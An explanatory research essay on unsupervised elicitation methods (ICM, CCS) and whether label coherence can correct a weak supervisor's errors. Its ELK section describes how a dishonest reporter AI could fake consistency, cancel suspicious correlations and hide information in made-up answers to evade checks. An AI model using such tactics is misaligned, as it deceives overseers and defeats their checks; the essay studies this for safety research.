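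The researchers don't attach numbers to this example, so the probabilities here are invented. Suppose that, given the other three labels, the model gives each label in the sensible set a probability of 0.90. In the complete inversion (true, false, true, false), each label gets 0.60. If all four labels are "True", each gets 0.91, because a run of "True" makes another "True" likely. With $\alpha = 50$ and natural logarithms, the scores are:

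| Labelling | Invented probability of each label | $\alpha P$ | $I$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Inverted | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| All true | 0.91 | −18.9 | 4 | −22.9 |

The inverted labelling satisfies both rules, so the inconsistency count doesn't rule it out. It loses on mutual predictability because the model learned in pretraining what "harmless" usually means, and three mislabelled examples only partly override that. The all-true labelling has the best mutual predictability of the three but loses because it contains two contradictions.

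The second result is close. If the model had given each label in the all-true set a probability of 0.93, that set would have scored −18.5 and won. At $\alpha = 50$, removing a contradictory pair raises the score only as much as increasing $P$ by 0.04 does. This fits Wen and colleagues' observation that maximising $U$ alone leaves many contradictions, which is why they added the repair step.

The inverted labelling could also come much closer to winning. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, study a related score in which the model predicts each label only from the labels before it:

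$$\chi(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_{i-1}, y_{i-1})\big).$$

If the model's predictions obey the rules of probability, this is the logarithm of the probability of the whole label set. ICM's score can be quite different. Suppose there are only statements 2 and 4, and the model gives a probability of 0.90 to both being true, 0.09 to both being false and 0.005 to each mixed case (again, invented numbers). The sequential score is 2.3 higher for "both true" than for "both false", because "both true" is ten times as likely. The mutual predictability score is only about 0.1 higher. Given that one statement is false, the model is 95% confident that the other is false too, so the wrong labels are almost as predictable from each other as the right ones are.

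The sequential score evaluates the first label without any other labels as context, so the model's initial estimate of the claim counts in full, whereas ICM evaluates every label with all the others as context. Qiu and colleagues point to a similar dispute in philosophy over whether beliefs can justify each other, which critics reject as circular.

### Why the basic search is slow

Changing one label changes the prompt for every other label, so ICM must recalculate all of $P$ at each step. That takes one forward pass (one run of the model on a prompt) for every labelled claim. As the set grows from nothing to $n$ claims, the average step needs about $n/2$ passes. Labelling $n$ claims therefore takes at least $n^2/2$ passes, which is about 33,000 for 256 claims and 3.3 million for 2,560.

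The true number is higher. In Wen and colleagues' test with 128 claims, each label took 2.0 to 3.9 steps on average, depending on the dataset. Comparing possible repairs requires further scoring. The prompts also get longer as the set grows, so the amount of text to process rises faster than the number of passes.

A single ICM search took Mahbub and colleagues four to six hours. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 claims with ICM, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H200s, which are high-end data-centre chips. On the same dataset, they labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes by bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples in the next. Bootstrapping never calculates $P$, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of claims. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*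 (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that use no labels on the target task. It tested bootstrapping instead of ICM's full search, citing much less computation and similar label accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling to avoid the recalculation. Their algorithm picks a question, draws a new answer given the current answers to all the others, and repeats. It doesn't need to calculate a total score or compare every possible answer, so it can handle open-ended responses as well as true-or-false labels.

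### The scalable version

Another practical limit of the basic search is that every labelled example must fit in the model's prompt. For Alpaca, a public dataset of chatbot replies, the limit was about 160 comparisons. A single example from the data used to train a commercial assistant can run to thousands of words or word fragments.

Wen and colleagues' scalable version replaces the examples in the prompt with fine-tuning. Measuring mutual predictability exactly would then mean fine-tuning a separate model for each label, on all the labels except that one. They approximate this by leaving out a group of labels at a time:

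1. Label all the claims with the model's own predictions and repair the contradictions.
2. Divide the claims at random into groups called folds, keeping logically linked claims in the same fold.
3. For each fold, fine-tune a model on all the other folds and use it to relabel the fold it has not seen.
4. Repair contradictions within each fold, then combine the new labels.
5. Fine-tune the model on the combined labels, and repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

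For example, with 5,000 claims in ten folds, each round takes ten fine-tuning runs on 4,500 claims each, which can run in parallel, and one more run on all 5,000. Linked claims stay in the same fold so that the model can't infer one label from another. If "A is better than B" were in the training folds with the label "True", the model could label "B is better than A" correctly without judging either reply.

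Repair also takes less computation in this version. For each set of linked claims, it keeps the label the model is most confident in and changes the others to agree. If that label is wrong, the error spreads to the rest of the set.

A comment on the forum post that announced *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes ICM as a search for the consistent label set with the lowest cross-validation error. Cross-validation normally tests a model by training it on part of a labelled dataset and checking its predictions on the rest. The labels are fixed, and a high error means the model is poor. ICM instead changes the labels until the predictions match them, so a low error shows that the labels follow a pattern the model can learn, but not that the labels are true.

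The scalable version differs from the basic search in more than speed. It has no temperature, never calculates $U$, and keeps the new labels from every fold without checking whether the overall score has improved. It also starts by labelling every claim with the model's own predictions, and the basic search often got stuck after this kind of start.

### Where weak labels could enter

ICM as published ignores the weak supervisor, but there are three natural places to put the supervisor's labels back in.

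The supervisor's labels could easily replace the eight random starting labels. But the search can overwrite its starting labels, and Wen and colleagues found that it usually recovers even when all of them are wrong, so the supervisor's correct labels may have little lasting influence either. Starting with the supervisor's labels on every claim would give them more influence, but the search might then get stuck near the supervisor's answers.

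The search could instead treat some labels as fixed. Mahbub and colleagues ran ICM once, found the question whose chosen label was hardest to predict from the others, and asked a human for the correct answer. They then fixed that answer and ran the search again, so the remaining labels had to fit it. This uses human effort where the model is least certain. But if a weak supervisor gives a wrong answer, no later step can correct it. In the toy case, fixing "lying is more harmless than honesty" as true would force statement 2 to be labelled false, and both wrong labels would then be among the examples the model uses to judge statements 3 and 4.

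A third option is to add agreement with the supervisor to the score:

$$U_w(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D) + \gamma\,M(D),$$

where $M$ is the number of labels that match the supervisor's and $\gamma$ is the value of each match. If $\gamma$ is zero, this is ordinary ICM, and if it is large enough, the best label set simply copies the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor labels all four toy statements the wrong way round. The sensible labelling leads the inverted one by 81 points, so the supervisor's labels win if $\gamma$ is above about 20. With real data, nobody would know in advance which values of $\gamma$ correct the supervisor and which copy its mistakes.

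Canavan and colleagues trained probes on a similar combination, adding the CCS loss on the questions of interest to an ordinary supervised loss. However, their supervised loss used correct labels on an easier task, so the probes weren't trained on a supervisor's errors.

Qiu and colleagues derive the balance between labels and coherence from theory instead of choosing it by hand. Their objective is the accuracy on $N$ given labels minus a penalty for incoherence:

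$$\text{accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 \Pr(D) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

$\Pr(D)$ is the probability of the complete label set according to the pretrained model, and $\delta$ is the chance that the resulting guarantee fails. The less probable the label set, the larger the penalty. For a set with a probability of $2^{-100}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.32 with 1,000 given labels and 0.10 with 10,000. Coherence therefore has less influence as the number of given labels grows. This is reasonable in Qiu and colleagues' setting because they assume the given labels are correct. If a supervisor with a systematic error supplied the labels, adding more would give that error more weight relative to coherence.

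## The case that coherence leads to truth

Searching for coherent labels can correct a supervisor's errors only if the most coherent labels tend to be true. Collin Burns, who was first author on the CCS paper and the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, set out the main argument for this in 2022. Burns expects a capable language model to track whether text is true, because this helps it predict what comes next. Truth also obeys logical rules that few other features do, so a search for features that obey them should find only a few. A little extra information should then be enough to identify truth among them.

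### Why a model would track truth

Burns compares truth with sentiment. A model that has read three favourable sentences in a film review can expect the fourth to be favourable too, so representing the reviewer's mood helps it predict the text. Similarly, a model that has read several true statements can expect more of them, so representing truth helps too.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Of the events the annotators were sure about, 2.1% had not happened. Two events from the same article were both in this group about twice as often as chance would predict. Whether an event happened is a loose proxy for whether the text is true, since an article can accurately report that a meeting did not take place.

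They then trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each example states two facts, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability $\rho$ both facts were correct, and otherwise both were filled in at random. A model that can tell from the first fact which kind of example it is reading can predict the second more accurately. With a large vocabulary, this lowers its loss on the second fact by

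$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are correct and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The models first memorised the individual facts, then more slowly developed a direction in their activations that separated true examples from false ones.

So there is a plausible reason for truth-like features to exist. But "true" in this experiment means the answer that appears most often in the training text, and the false answers are random rather than shared misconceptions. If most of the text repeated the same mistake, the model would treat it as true.

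Burns also expected the feature to be easy to read, perhaps as a single direction in the activations. More recent evidence is mixed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes with correct labels at every layer of four models. In a Llama model with 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect by layer 4. But on sentences containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly all the false sentences above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, usable directions appeared only in later layers.

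A negation rule would reject the feature in the early layers. That feature gives a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so the two probabilities can't add up to 1. Burns's argument relies on this kind of filtering. The differences between tasks are less encouraging, because a model with one truth-like feature for geography and another for arithmetic has more candidate features.

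### Narrowing the list

Burns thought a future model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, such as whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so. It could probably also work out whether Bill Gates would agree with a statement, but this would seldom be useful unless someone asked.

One way to find the candidates would be to train a probe that obeys the consistency rules, then a second whose answers are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Requiring no correlation, however, would miss the most important case, which is telling truth from human opinion. If human opinion is right on 90% of a balanced set of true-or-false questions, its correlation with the truth is about 0.8, so the search would skip one after finding the other. The method would have to look for features that differ on some questions and let them agree on the rest.

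Choosing among $n$ candidates takes $\log_2 n$ bits of information. Burns expected to need one to three bits (two to eight candidates) and thought even ten bits (1,024 candidates) might be manageable. By comparison, specifying the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions one by one takes 1,000 bits.

The last few bits might not require any correct labels. On a question that no human can answer, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50/50, while the feature for the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1. This difference would identify the two features, and researchers could then read the model's belief even on questions where people are confidently wrong. The test requires some questions where the humans know that they don't know the answer, so it would fail with a supervisor who has a confident opinion about everything.

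This approach would also be easier to test than human feedback, because a method that never uses human judgements treats easy and hard questions alike. Burns therefore took the method's success on questions that people can check as some evidence that it would also work on questions they can't.

Burns acknowledged that this inference could fail because the truth-like feature in current models may only represent what a human would say is true. If so, success with current models doesn't show that a method can distinguish the truth from what a human would say. Burns estimated a 75% to 80% probability that future models would represent the truth about questions beyond human knowledge in a similarly simple way, or could easily be modified to do so.

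An early objection was that this argument depends mostly on simplicity. If honest answers are much simpler to read from a model than answers chosen to please the supervisor, ordinary training with a penalty on complexity should also find them, and the consistency rules add little. But if they aren't simpler, the rules may not be enough. I think this objection identifies the crux, though Burns replied that several properties together might identify the truth even when simplicity alone does not.

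### What CCS achieved

The CCS paper was the first test of the argument. Its premise, as Burns and colleagues put it, was that truth satisfies "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". They tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, common sense and reading comprehension. These are the averages for five of the models, leaving out one that had already trained on most of the datasets:

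| Method | Accuracy | Variation between prompts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that half are "yes" | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| Main direction of difference within contrast pairs | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between the model's own answers and the supervised probe. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, which suggests it was detecting something more general than the tone of a review. In some cases a single contrast pair was enough to train a good probe.

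The method in the second row of the table uses no consistency loss, yet it did almost as well as CCS. It subtracts the activations of one statement in each pair from those of the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Truth therefore seems to have been a prominent feature of these contrast pairs, and the consistency rule may have done little to select it.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered incorrectly. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on the same model, at 83.8% compared with 82.1% before, so the model's activations seem to have still encoded correct answers that it did not output. Starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect, however, so the drop may have been due more to the unfamiliar format than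 to the false answers.

### One concept for all the labels

Wen and colleagues rely on mutual predictability to rule out the unrelated features that CCS often finds. Mutual predictability is meant to make all the labels reflect a single concept.

Mutual predictability is a stronger constraint than the negation rule alone. With 20 unrelated questions, each written as a contrast pair, there are $2^{20}$ (roughly one million) ways to give the two statements in every pair opposite labels, and all of them satisfy the negation rule. Most of these labellings look arbitrary, so a model that sees 19 of the answers cannot predict the twentieth. Only labellings that follow a pattern the model recognises, such as "true statements" or "things most people believe", do well on mutual predictability.

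CCS doesn't choose freely among the million labellings either, because its probe has to produce all the answers from one direction in the activations. ICM adds the requirement that the model can learn the concept from examples and apply it to new ones. An accidental feature of the activations is less likely to pass this test, but a concept that people often write about could pass it easily, even if that concept isn't truth.

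Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base versions of Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. They fine-tuned each model on the labels that ICM had found, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the dataset's own labels:

| Task | Training claims | ICM labels | Dataset's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
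| GSM8K | 2,560 | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 2,048 | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The dataset's labels are ground truth for the first two tasks and crowdsourced human preferences for Alpaca. Without examples or fine-tuning, the base models scored at or near chance, about 48%, 60% and 50%. The researchers also fine-tuned models on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chatbot, using the majority of its ten answers to each question. These models scored 75.1%, 81.9% and 65.2%, all lower than ICM.

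ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 percentage points, even though the researchers used CCS's best layer and the better of its two possible answers. The comparison doesn't isolate mutual predictability, because ICM fine-tunes the whole model while CCS only trains a probe. A researcher who commented on the announcement by Wen and colleagues later became more sceptical that mutual predictability caused the gains.

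TruthfulQA seems the most relevant of the three benchmarks, because a search that just returned popular beliefs should do badly on it. But the consistency rule used there leaked information about the correct labels, and later attempts to reproduce ICM's results have not always succeeded. On GSM8K, a wrong solution usually contains a slip in the working rather than a mistaken belief. Alpaca measures which replies people prefer, so there is no fact for a supervisor to be wrong about.

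### Beating human annotators

In the experiment that bears most directly on surpassing a supervisor, the model had to judge which of two blog posts was more likely to have been written by a man, a task that people find difficult. Wen and colleagues chose this task to study an ability that base models already have. For a human comparison, they recruited five native English speakers with extensive reading and writing experience.

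The annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model fine-tuned on ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time, close to the 80.5% from fine-tuning on the true labels, so the annotators' limits did not hold it back. If ICM had found the concept "what a person would guess", its accuracy should have been close to 60%. To be about 20 points more accurate than the annotators, the model must have disagreed with them on at least one pair in five, and been right more often than they were on those pairs.

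Most benchmarks use careful human labels as the standard of correctness, so a model can get a perfect score by predicting those labels. Here the correct answer is a fact about the author that doesn't depend on what the annotators think. The result therefore shows that coherence can lead to better answers than a human supervisor would give.

It is less clear what this implies for a supervisor with systematic errors. The annotators' 60% accuracy could reflect stereotypes about how men and women write, or mostly guessing. ICM also never saw their labels, so the model had no examples of their mistakes to imitate. In addition, pretraining text contains many posts whose authors mention their gender, so a model can learn how men's and women's writing actually differs without relying on anyone's opinion. On many questions that matter for AI safety, however, the text may contain little except opinions.

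### A production assistant

The revised ICM paper also reports a test on a commercial model. The researchers used ICM to train a reward model, which scores chatbot replies, without human labels. They then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet to write replies that scored well. They trained a second assistant the same way, but its reward model had learned from the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses in production. Each assistant trained for 250,000 episodes.

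The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained with ICM scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were particularly good. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the results show how well each assistant matched Anthropic's existing standards for a good reply. They provide little evidence about whether either assistant was right when those standards were wrong.

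On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models choose the better reply, reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM beat those trained on 512 human labels by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2% with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. When both were trained on 5,000 comparisons, ICM labels did slightly better than human labels with Haiku but worse with Sonnet. On two of the hardest parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

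This counts somewhat against the hope that coherence becomes more useful as models improve, because the stronger model gained more from good human labels than from what it could find for itself. Wen and colleagues argue that coherence should outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the task, because the labels would then be the limiting factor. That is plausible, and the gender task is a small example, but the Sonnet results don't yet show such a trend.

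### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, using four open-weight base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgements from the Norm Bank collection, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Chatbot versions of the same models were less accurate, with or without examples in the prompt.

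The gains on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory, depended heavily on the type of question. Accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 65% to 86% with the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% with Mistral 7B. Accuracy on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, rose only from 52% to 60% with the Llama model and from 49% to 60% with Mistral 7B.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent moral reasoning abilities. But accuracy here means agreement with the people who labelled the data. Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of what participants thought, without claiming that the participants were right. We would therefore expect high accuracy if ICM finds widely shared beliefs, so high accuracy can't show whether it has found those beliefs or moral truth, if there is such a thing.

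The study also reports that ICM reduced social bias. The test consists of 8,094 statements that a certain group has, or should have, a certain human right, and a model makes an error when it fails to affirm one. The error rate was 4.1% with ICM, compared with 11.97% for the base models and 9.85% for the chatbots. However, labelling every statement "True" would give an error rate of zero, and uniform labels score well on mutual predictability unless a consistency rule prevents them. Some of the statements are also doubtful as factual claims, since not every group has every right in practice. The lower error rate may therefore reflect more uniform labelling as much as better judgement.

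### What this predicts for a mistaken supervisor

The supervisor in the earlier example mislabels 100 of 1,000 questions because they believe heavy objects fall faster. If coherence leads to truth, a coherence search should correct those 100 labels, not just random slips. The student knows many things that conflict with the misconception, such as how pendulums swing and what happened when an astronaut dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon. Labels based on the misconception should therefore fit less well with the other 900 than correct ones would.

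If coherence leads to truth, supervisors with different misconceptions should also lead to nearly the same final labels, because their own labels would serve only to indicate the task. More capable students should correct more of the supervisor's errors, because they know more that conflicts with each error.

Some indirect evidence supports combining weak labels with a coherence search. In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on weak labels, then used correct labels to train probes on the models' activations. The probes averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for probes on models without the fine-tuning, and were noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned models' own answers. Training on a supervisor's flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the models' activations. A coherence search would still have to find those answers without correct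 labels.

A small difference in how predictable each label is can determine which set of labels ICM scores higher. Suppose that, given all the other labels in its set, the model gives each of the 100 disputed labels a probability of 0.95 in the true set and 0.90 in the supervisor's set, and that the other 900 labels are equally predictable in both. (These probabilities are invented.) The true set's mutual predictability is then higher by $100 \times \ln(0.95/0.90) \approx 5.4$, which gives it a lead of about 270 points at the usual $\alpha$ of 50. If the two probabilities were swapped, the set with the supervisor's misconception would lead by the same margin.

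## The case that a supervisor's beliefs are just as coherent

A coherence search would keep a supervisor's misconceptions if people's beliefs fit together as well as the facts do. Christiano and colleagues faced a version of this problem in the 2021 report that introduced the direct translator and the human simulator. They considered using consistency checks to tell the two reporters apart, then worked out how a human simulator might pass them.

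### Consistency checks in the diamond vault

The human simulator answers as a person watching the video would. It treats each video separately, so its answers may look odd when compared. Suppose two almost identical break-ins both involve camera tampering, but the tampering is visible in only one video. The human simulator reports tampering only in that video, while the direct translator reports it in both. A training process that compares answers across many inputs could penalise the human simulator for answering differently in such similar cases.

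Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example. The vault's AI has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. But some of its plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it assigns tampering a 49% probability for these plans. A person sees nothing special about the memory access and would still say 1%.

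With these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The direct translator attributes nearly all of those cases to tampering. The human simulator starts from the picture and works back to a person's explanation of it. A person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator splits the cases evenly:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
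|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

In the human simulator's answers, the two events rarely happen together, because either one alone would explain the picture. Training could penalise this suspicious correlation without anyone knowing where the diamond was.

A dishonest reporter could still pass the check by starting from the human simulator's answers, looking for correlations that the check would flag, and adjusting the answers to cancel them. Adjusting them in the right direction requires finding where the person's expectations about the camera are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would reveal these errors, but might take more computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model twice the size of the person's own could find them instead. If the predictor is a trillion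 times the size of the person's model, running this model repeatedly would take little computation by comparison.

They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. But they call their argument that cheating would take little computation "very far from watertight". The reporter isn't given the other inputs that the check will compare with the current one, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Preparing for all of them might take more computation than answering honestly. Their hope for consistency checks therefore rests on how much computation cheating requires, not on dishonest answers being inconsistent in principle.

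The checks can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues note that a check based on a person's expectations has to allow for the person's errors without becoming trivial. The rule that a statement and its negation need opposite labels avoids this problem. But if a weak supervisor adds the rule that the heavier object always lands first, truthful answers will break it.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind the report, offered prizes for better training methods and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a popular approach that rewards a reporter for giving a second AI useful information, such as clues about the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could hide this information in made-up answers to questions that people can't settle. Some entrants therefore added consistency constraints to stop the reporter from inventing each answer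 independently.

The center's counterexample was a reporter that encodes information in its answers about facts the constraints leave free. For example, what is happening on the dark side of the moon has no bearing on the other answers. Designers could leave out such irrelevant questions, but whether someone has tampered with the camera may be just as unconstrained, because successful tampering leaves no trace in the observations. The center still awarded prizes to these proposals because the counterexample also assumes, pessimistically, that the reporter can encode information this way without too much computation.

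Another prize-winning idea was to require similar answers in similar situations. If a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames, the human simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", while the direct translator's answer barely changes. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which case honest answers would look erratic too, because a small change to the predictor, such as inserting "not", can greatly change what it represents.

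### Two theorems about CCS

The vault arguments concern hypothetical reporters, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss does not inherently favour truth. Its first theorem shows that for any feature $h$ that gives each question a 0 or a 1, some classifier has zero CCS loss and gives exactly $h$ as its answers. The feature could be the true answer, the supervisor's answer, or whether the question has an even number of letters.

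The proof takes a few lines. For each question $q$, let the classifier output the feature on one half of the contrast pair and its opposite on the other:

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

Both penalties are then zero:

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 = \left[h(q) - h(q)\right]^2 = 0,$$

$$\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2 = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0.$$

The second line holds because either $h(q)$ or $1 - h(q)$ is 0. CCS's final answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which here equals $h(q)$. Real probes output probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so they can approach zero loss but not reach it.

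The second theorem covers imperfect classifiers. Any classifier can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of yes-or-no answers and has the same loss. The conversion replaces the probability $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever the classifier's answer differs from the chosen one, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

For example, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.2 and 0.4, which turns a "yes" into a "no". The consistency penalty is 0.16 in both cases. The original confidence penalty would fall from 0.36 to 0.04, because it is smaller for two low probabilities than for two high ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a corrected loss that removes this bias.

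Neither theorem shows which classifier will result from training. A classifier based on letter counts is possible in theory, but a probe that reads a model's activations may be unable to express it, and training may never find it. The outcome depends on the prompt, the training algorithm and the model. Farquhar and colleagues see no robust reason to expect any of these to favour truth, and in their experiments the probes often learned something other than truth.

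The theorems also apply only to the CCS loss. ICM would reject most arbitrary features, such as letter counts, because their labels predict one another poorly, but a supervisor's beliefs are much less arbitrary.

### Why a model would represent many people's beliefs

Burns expected language models to track truth because doing so helps them predict text. The same reasoning applies to what writers believe. If a horoscope warns that Mercury is in retrograde, it will probably go on to advise against signing contracts. A model that represents the astrologer's beliefs will predict that advice better than one that represents only the facts about Mercury. Since many kinds of people write the training text, representing many sets of beliefs helps the model predict it.

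One person's beliefs also tend to predict each other. Someone who thinks the Moon landings were faked will probably say that the photographs came from a studio and that the astronauts lied. Labels for "what this person would say" would obey the negation rule, stay the same across paraphrases and do well on mutual predictability. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated searches to still confuse a simulated character's knowledge with the model's own. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that the predictor in the vault example already needs a good model of human behaviour, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model.

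There is some evidence that models represent beliefs separately from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to detect true statements and another to detect statements that people in a particular historical era believed. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, so the second was not just a noisier version of the first. This shows that a model can hold the information a search for popular belief would need, but not that an unsupervised search would choose it, because the researchers used labels to find both directions. They also caution that their truth probe may track how plausible a statement sounds.

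Simulated beliefs may be less coherent than this argument assumes. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tested language models that simulated people with opinions, and found that they gave incompatible probabilities when asked how likely a statement was to be true and how likely it was to be false. A negation rule would penalise such answers. However, the probabilities a model writes down may differ from those a probe would find in its activations. Also, if the model's own answers break the rule just as often as the simulated ones, the rule gives truth no advantage.

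### Why consistency cannot identify truth

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that even perfect consistency would be too weak a test. They tried CCS on simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible with this method. In the model's last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had adjusted the activations to hide it.

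Their general argument is that many properties obey the laws of probability as well as truth does. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{ or not } P) = 1.$$

The probability that $x$ is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that $x$ is false or not commonly believed, is 1. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that a consistency test can't distinguish "true" from "true and commonly believed".

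The equation is correct, but it doesn't quite describe a contrast pair. A negation rule compares the score for $x$ with the score for "not $x$", and the second half of the equation is a different claim. The difference matters when most people are wrong. Let $x$ be "heavy objects fall faster than light ones, ignoring air resistance", and suppose that most people believe it:

| Feature | Score for $x$ | Score for "not $x$" | Sum |
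|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both mixtures of truth and belief violate the negation rule here. Plain common belief satisfies it, and this is the greater worry in weak-to-strong training. Levinstein and Herrmann mention this case too, so their conclusion still holds, even though the rule excludes their main example.

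Adding more laws of probability wouldn't change this, because a perfectly consistent person's beliefs satisfy all of them, no matter how many of those beliefs are false. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that the full set of laws would exclude some properties, but think it would be far from enough to single out truth.

Philosophers have long raised the same problem against coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. According to the isolation objection, a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and still have no connection to the world. Moritz Schlick argued in 1934 that if coherence were the test of truth, a fairy tale without contradictions would be as true as a work of history. Laurence BonJour, defending coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), replied that a justified system must also give weight to observations, which occur whether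 or not they fit the existing beliefs. A weak-to-strong student has no comparable source, because its information comes from pretraining text and weak labels, and people who share the supervisor's misconceptions may have written both.

### Supervisors who contradict themselves

The best reply to the whole argument is that real people are not perfectly consistent. The truth never contradicts itself, but enough varied questions might reveal contradictions in a supervisor's mistaken beliefs.

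Galileo used this strategy against the idea that heavy objects fall faster. If you tie a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. A supervisor who accepts both conclusions contradicts themselves, and a constraint linking the two questions would reveal the contradiction.

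Revealing a contradiction doesn't determine how to resolve it. The supervisor could give up the misconception, or could decide that two stones tied together count as one heavy object, so the light one no longer slows the heavy one. The second option is bad physics, but it removes this contradiction and changes fewer of the supervisor's other answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes a similar problem with language models. Finding a contradiction in a model's statements is easy, but if the model only produces text, it isn't obvious what evidence would show which statement it really believes.

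A student trained on the supervisor's labels could therefore learn a tidied-up version of the supervisor's beliefs. In the earlier example, the misconception about falling objects accounts for 100 wrong labels out of 1,000. Suppose that ten of the 900 correct labels contradict it, perhaps because the supervisor remembers the hammer and feather on the Moon. The tidied-up version applies the misconception to those ten questions as well:

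| What the student learns | Weak labels matched | Contradictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's exact answers | 1,000 | 10 | 90% |
| The tidied-up beliefs | 990 | 0 | 89% |
| The truth | 900 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose each mismatched label adds 1 to the loss and each contradiction adds $\lambda$. The exact copy then has a loss of $10\lambda$, the tidied-up beliefs 10 and the truth 100. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the constraints do stop the student from copying its supervisor exactly, as predicted in the reply. But the student learns the tidied-up beliefs, which have the lowest loss, and ends up slightly less accurate than its supervisor.

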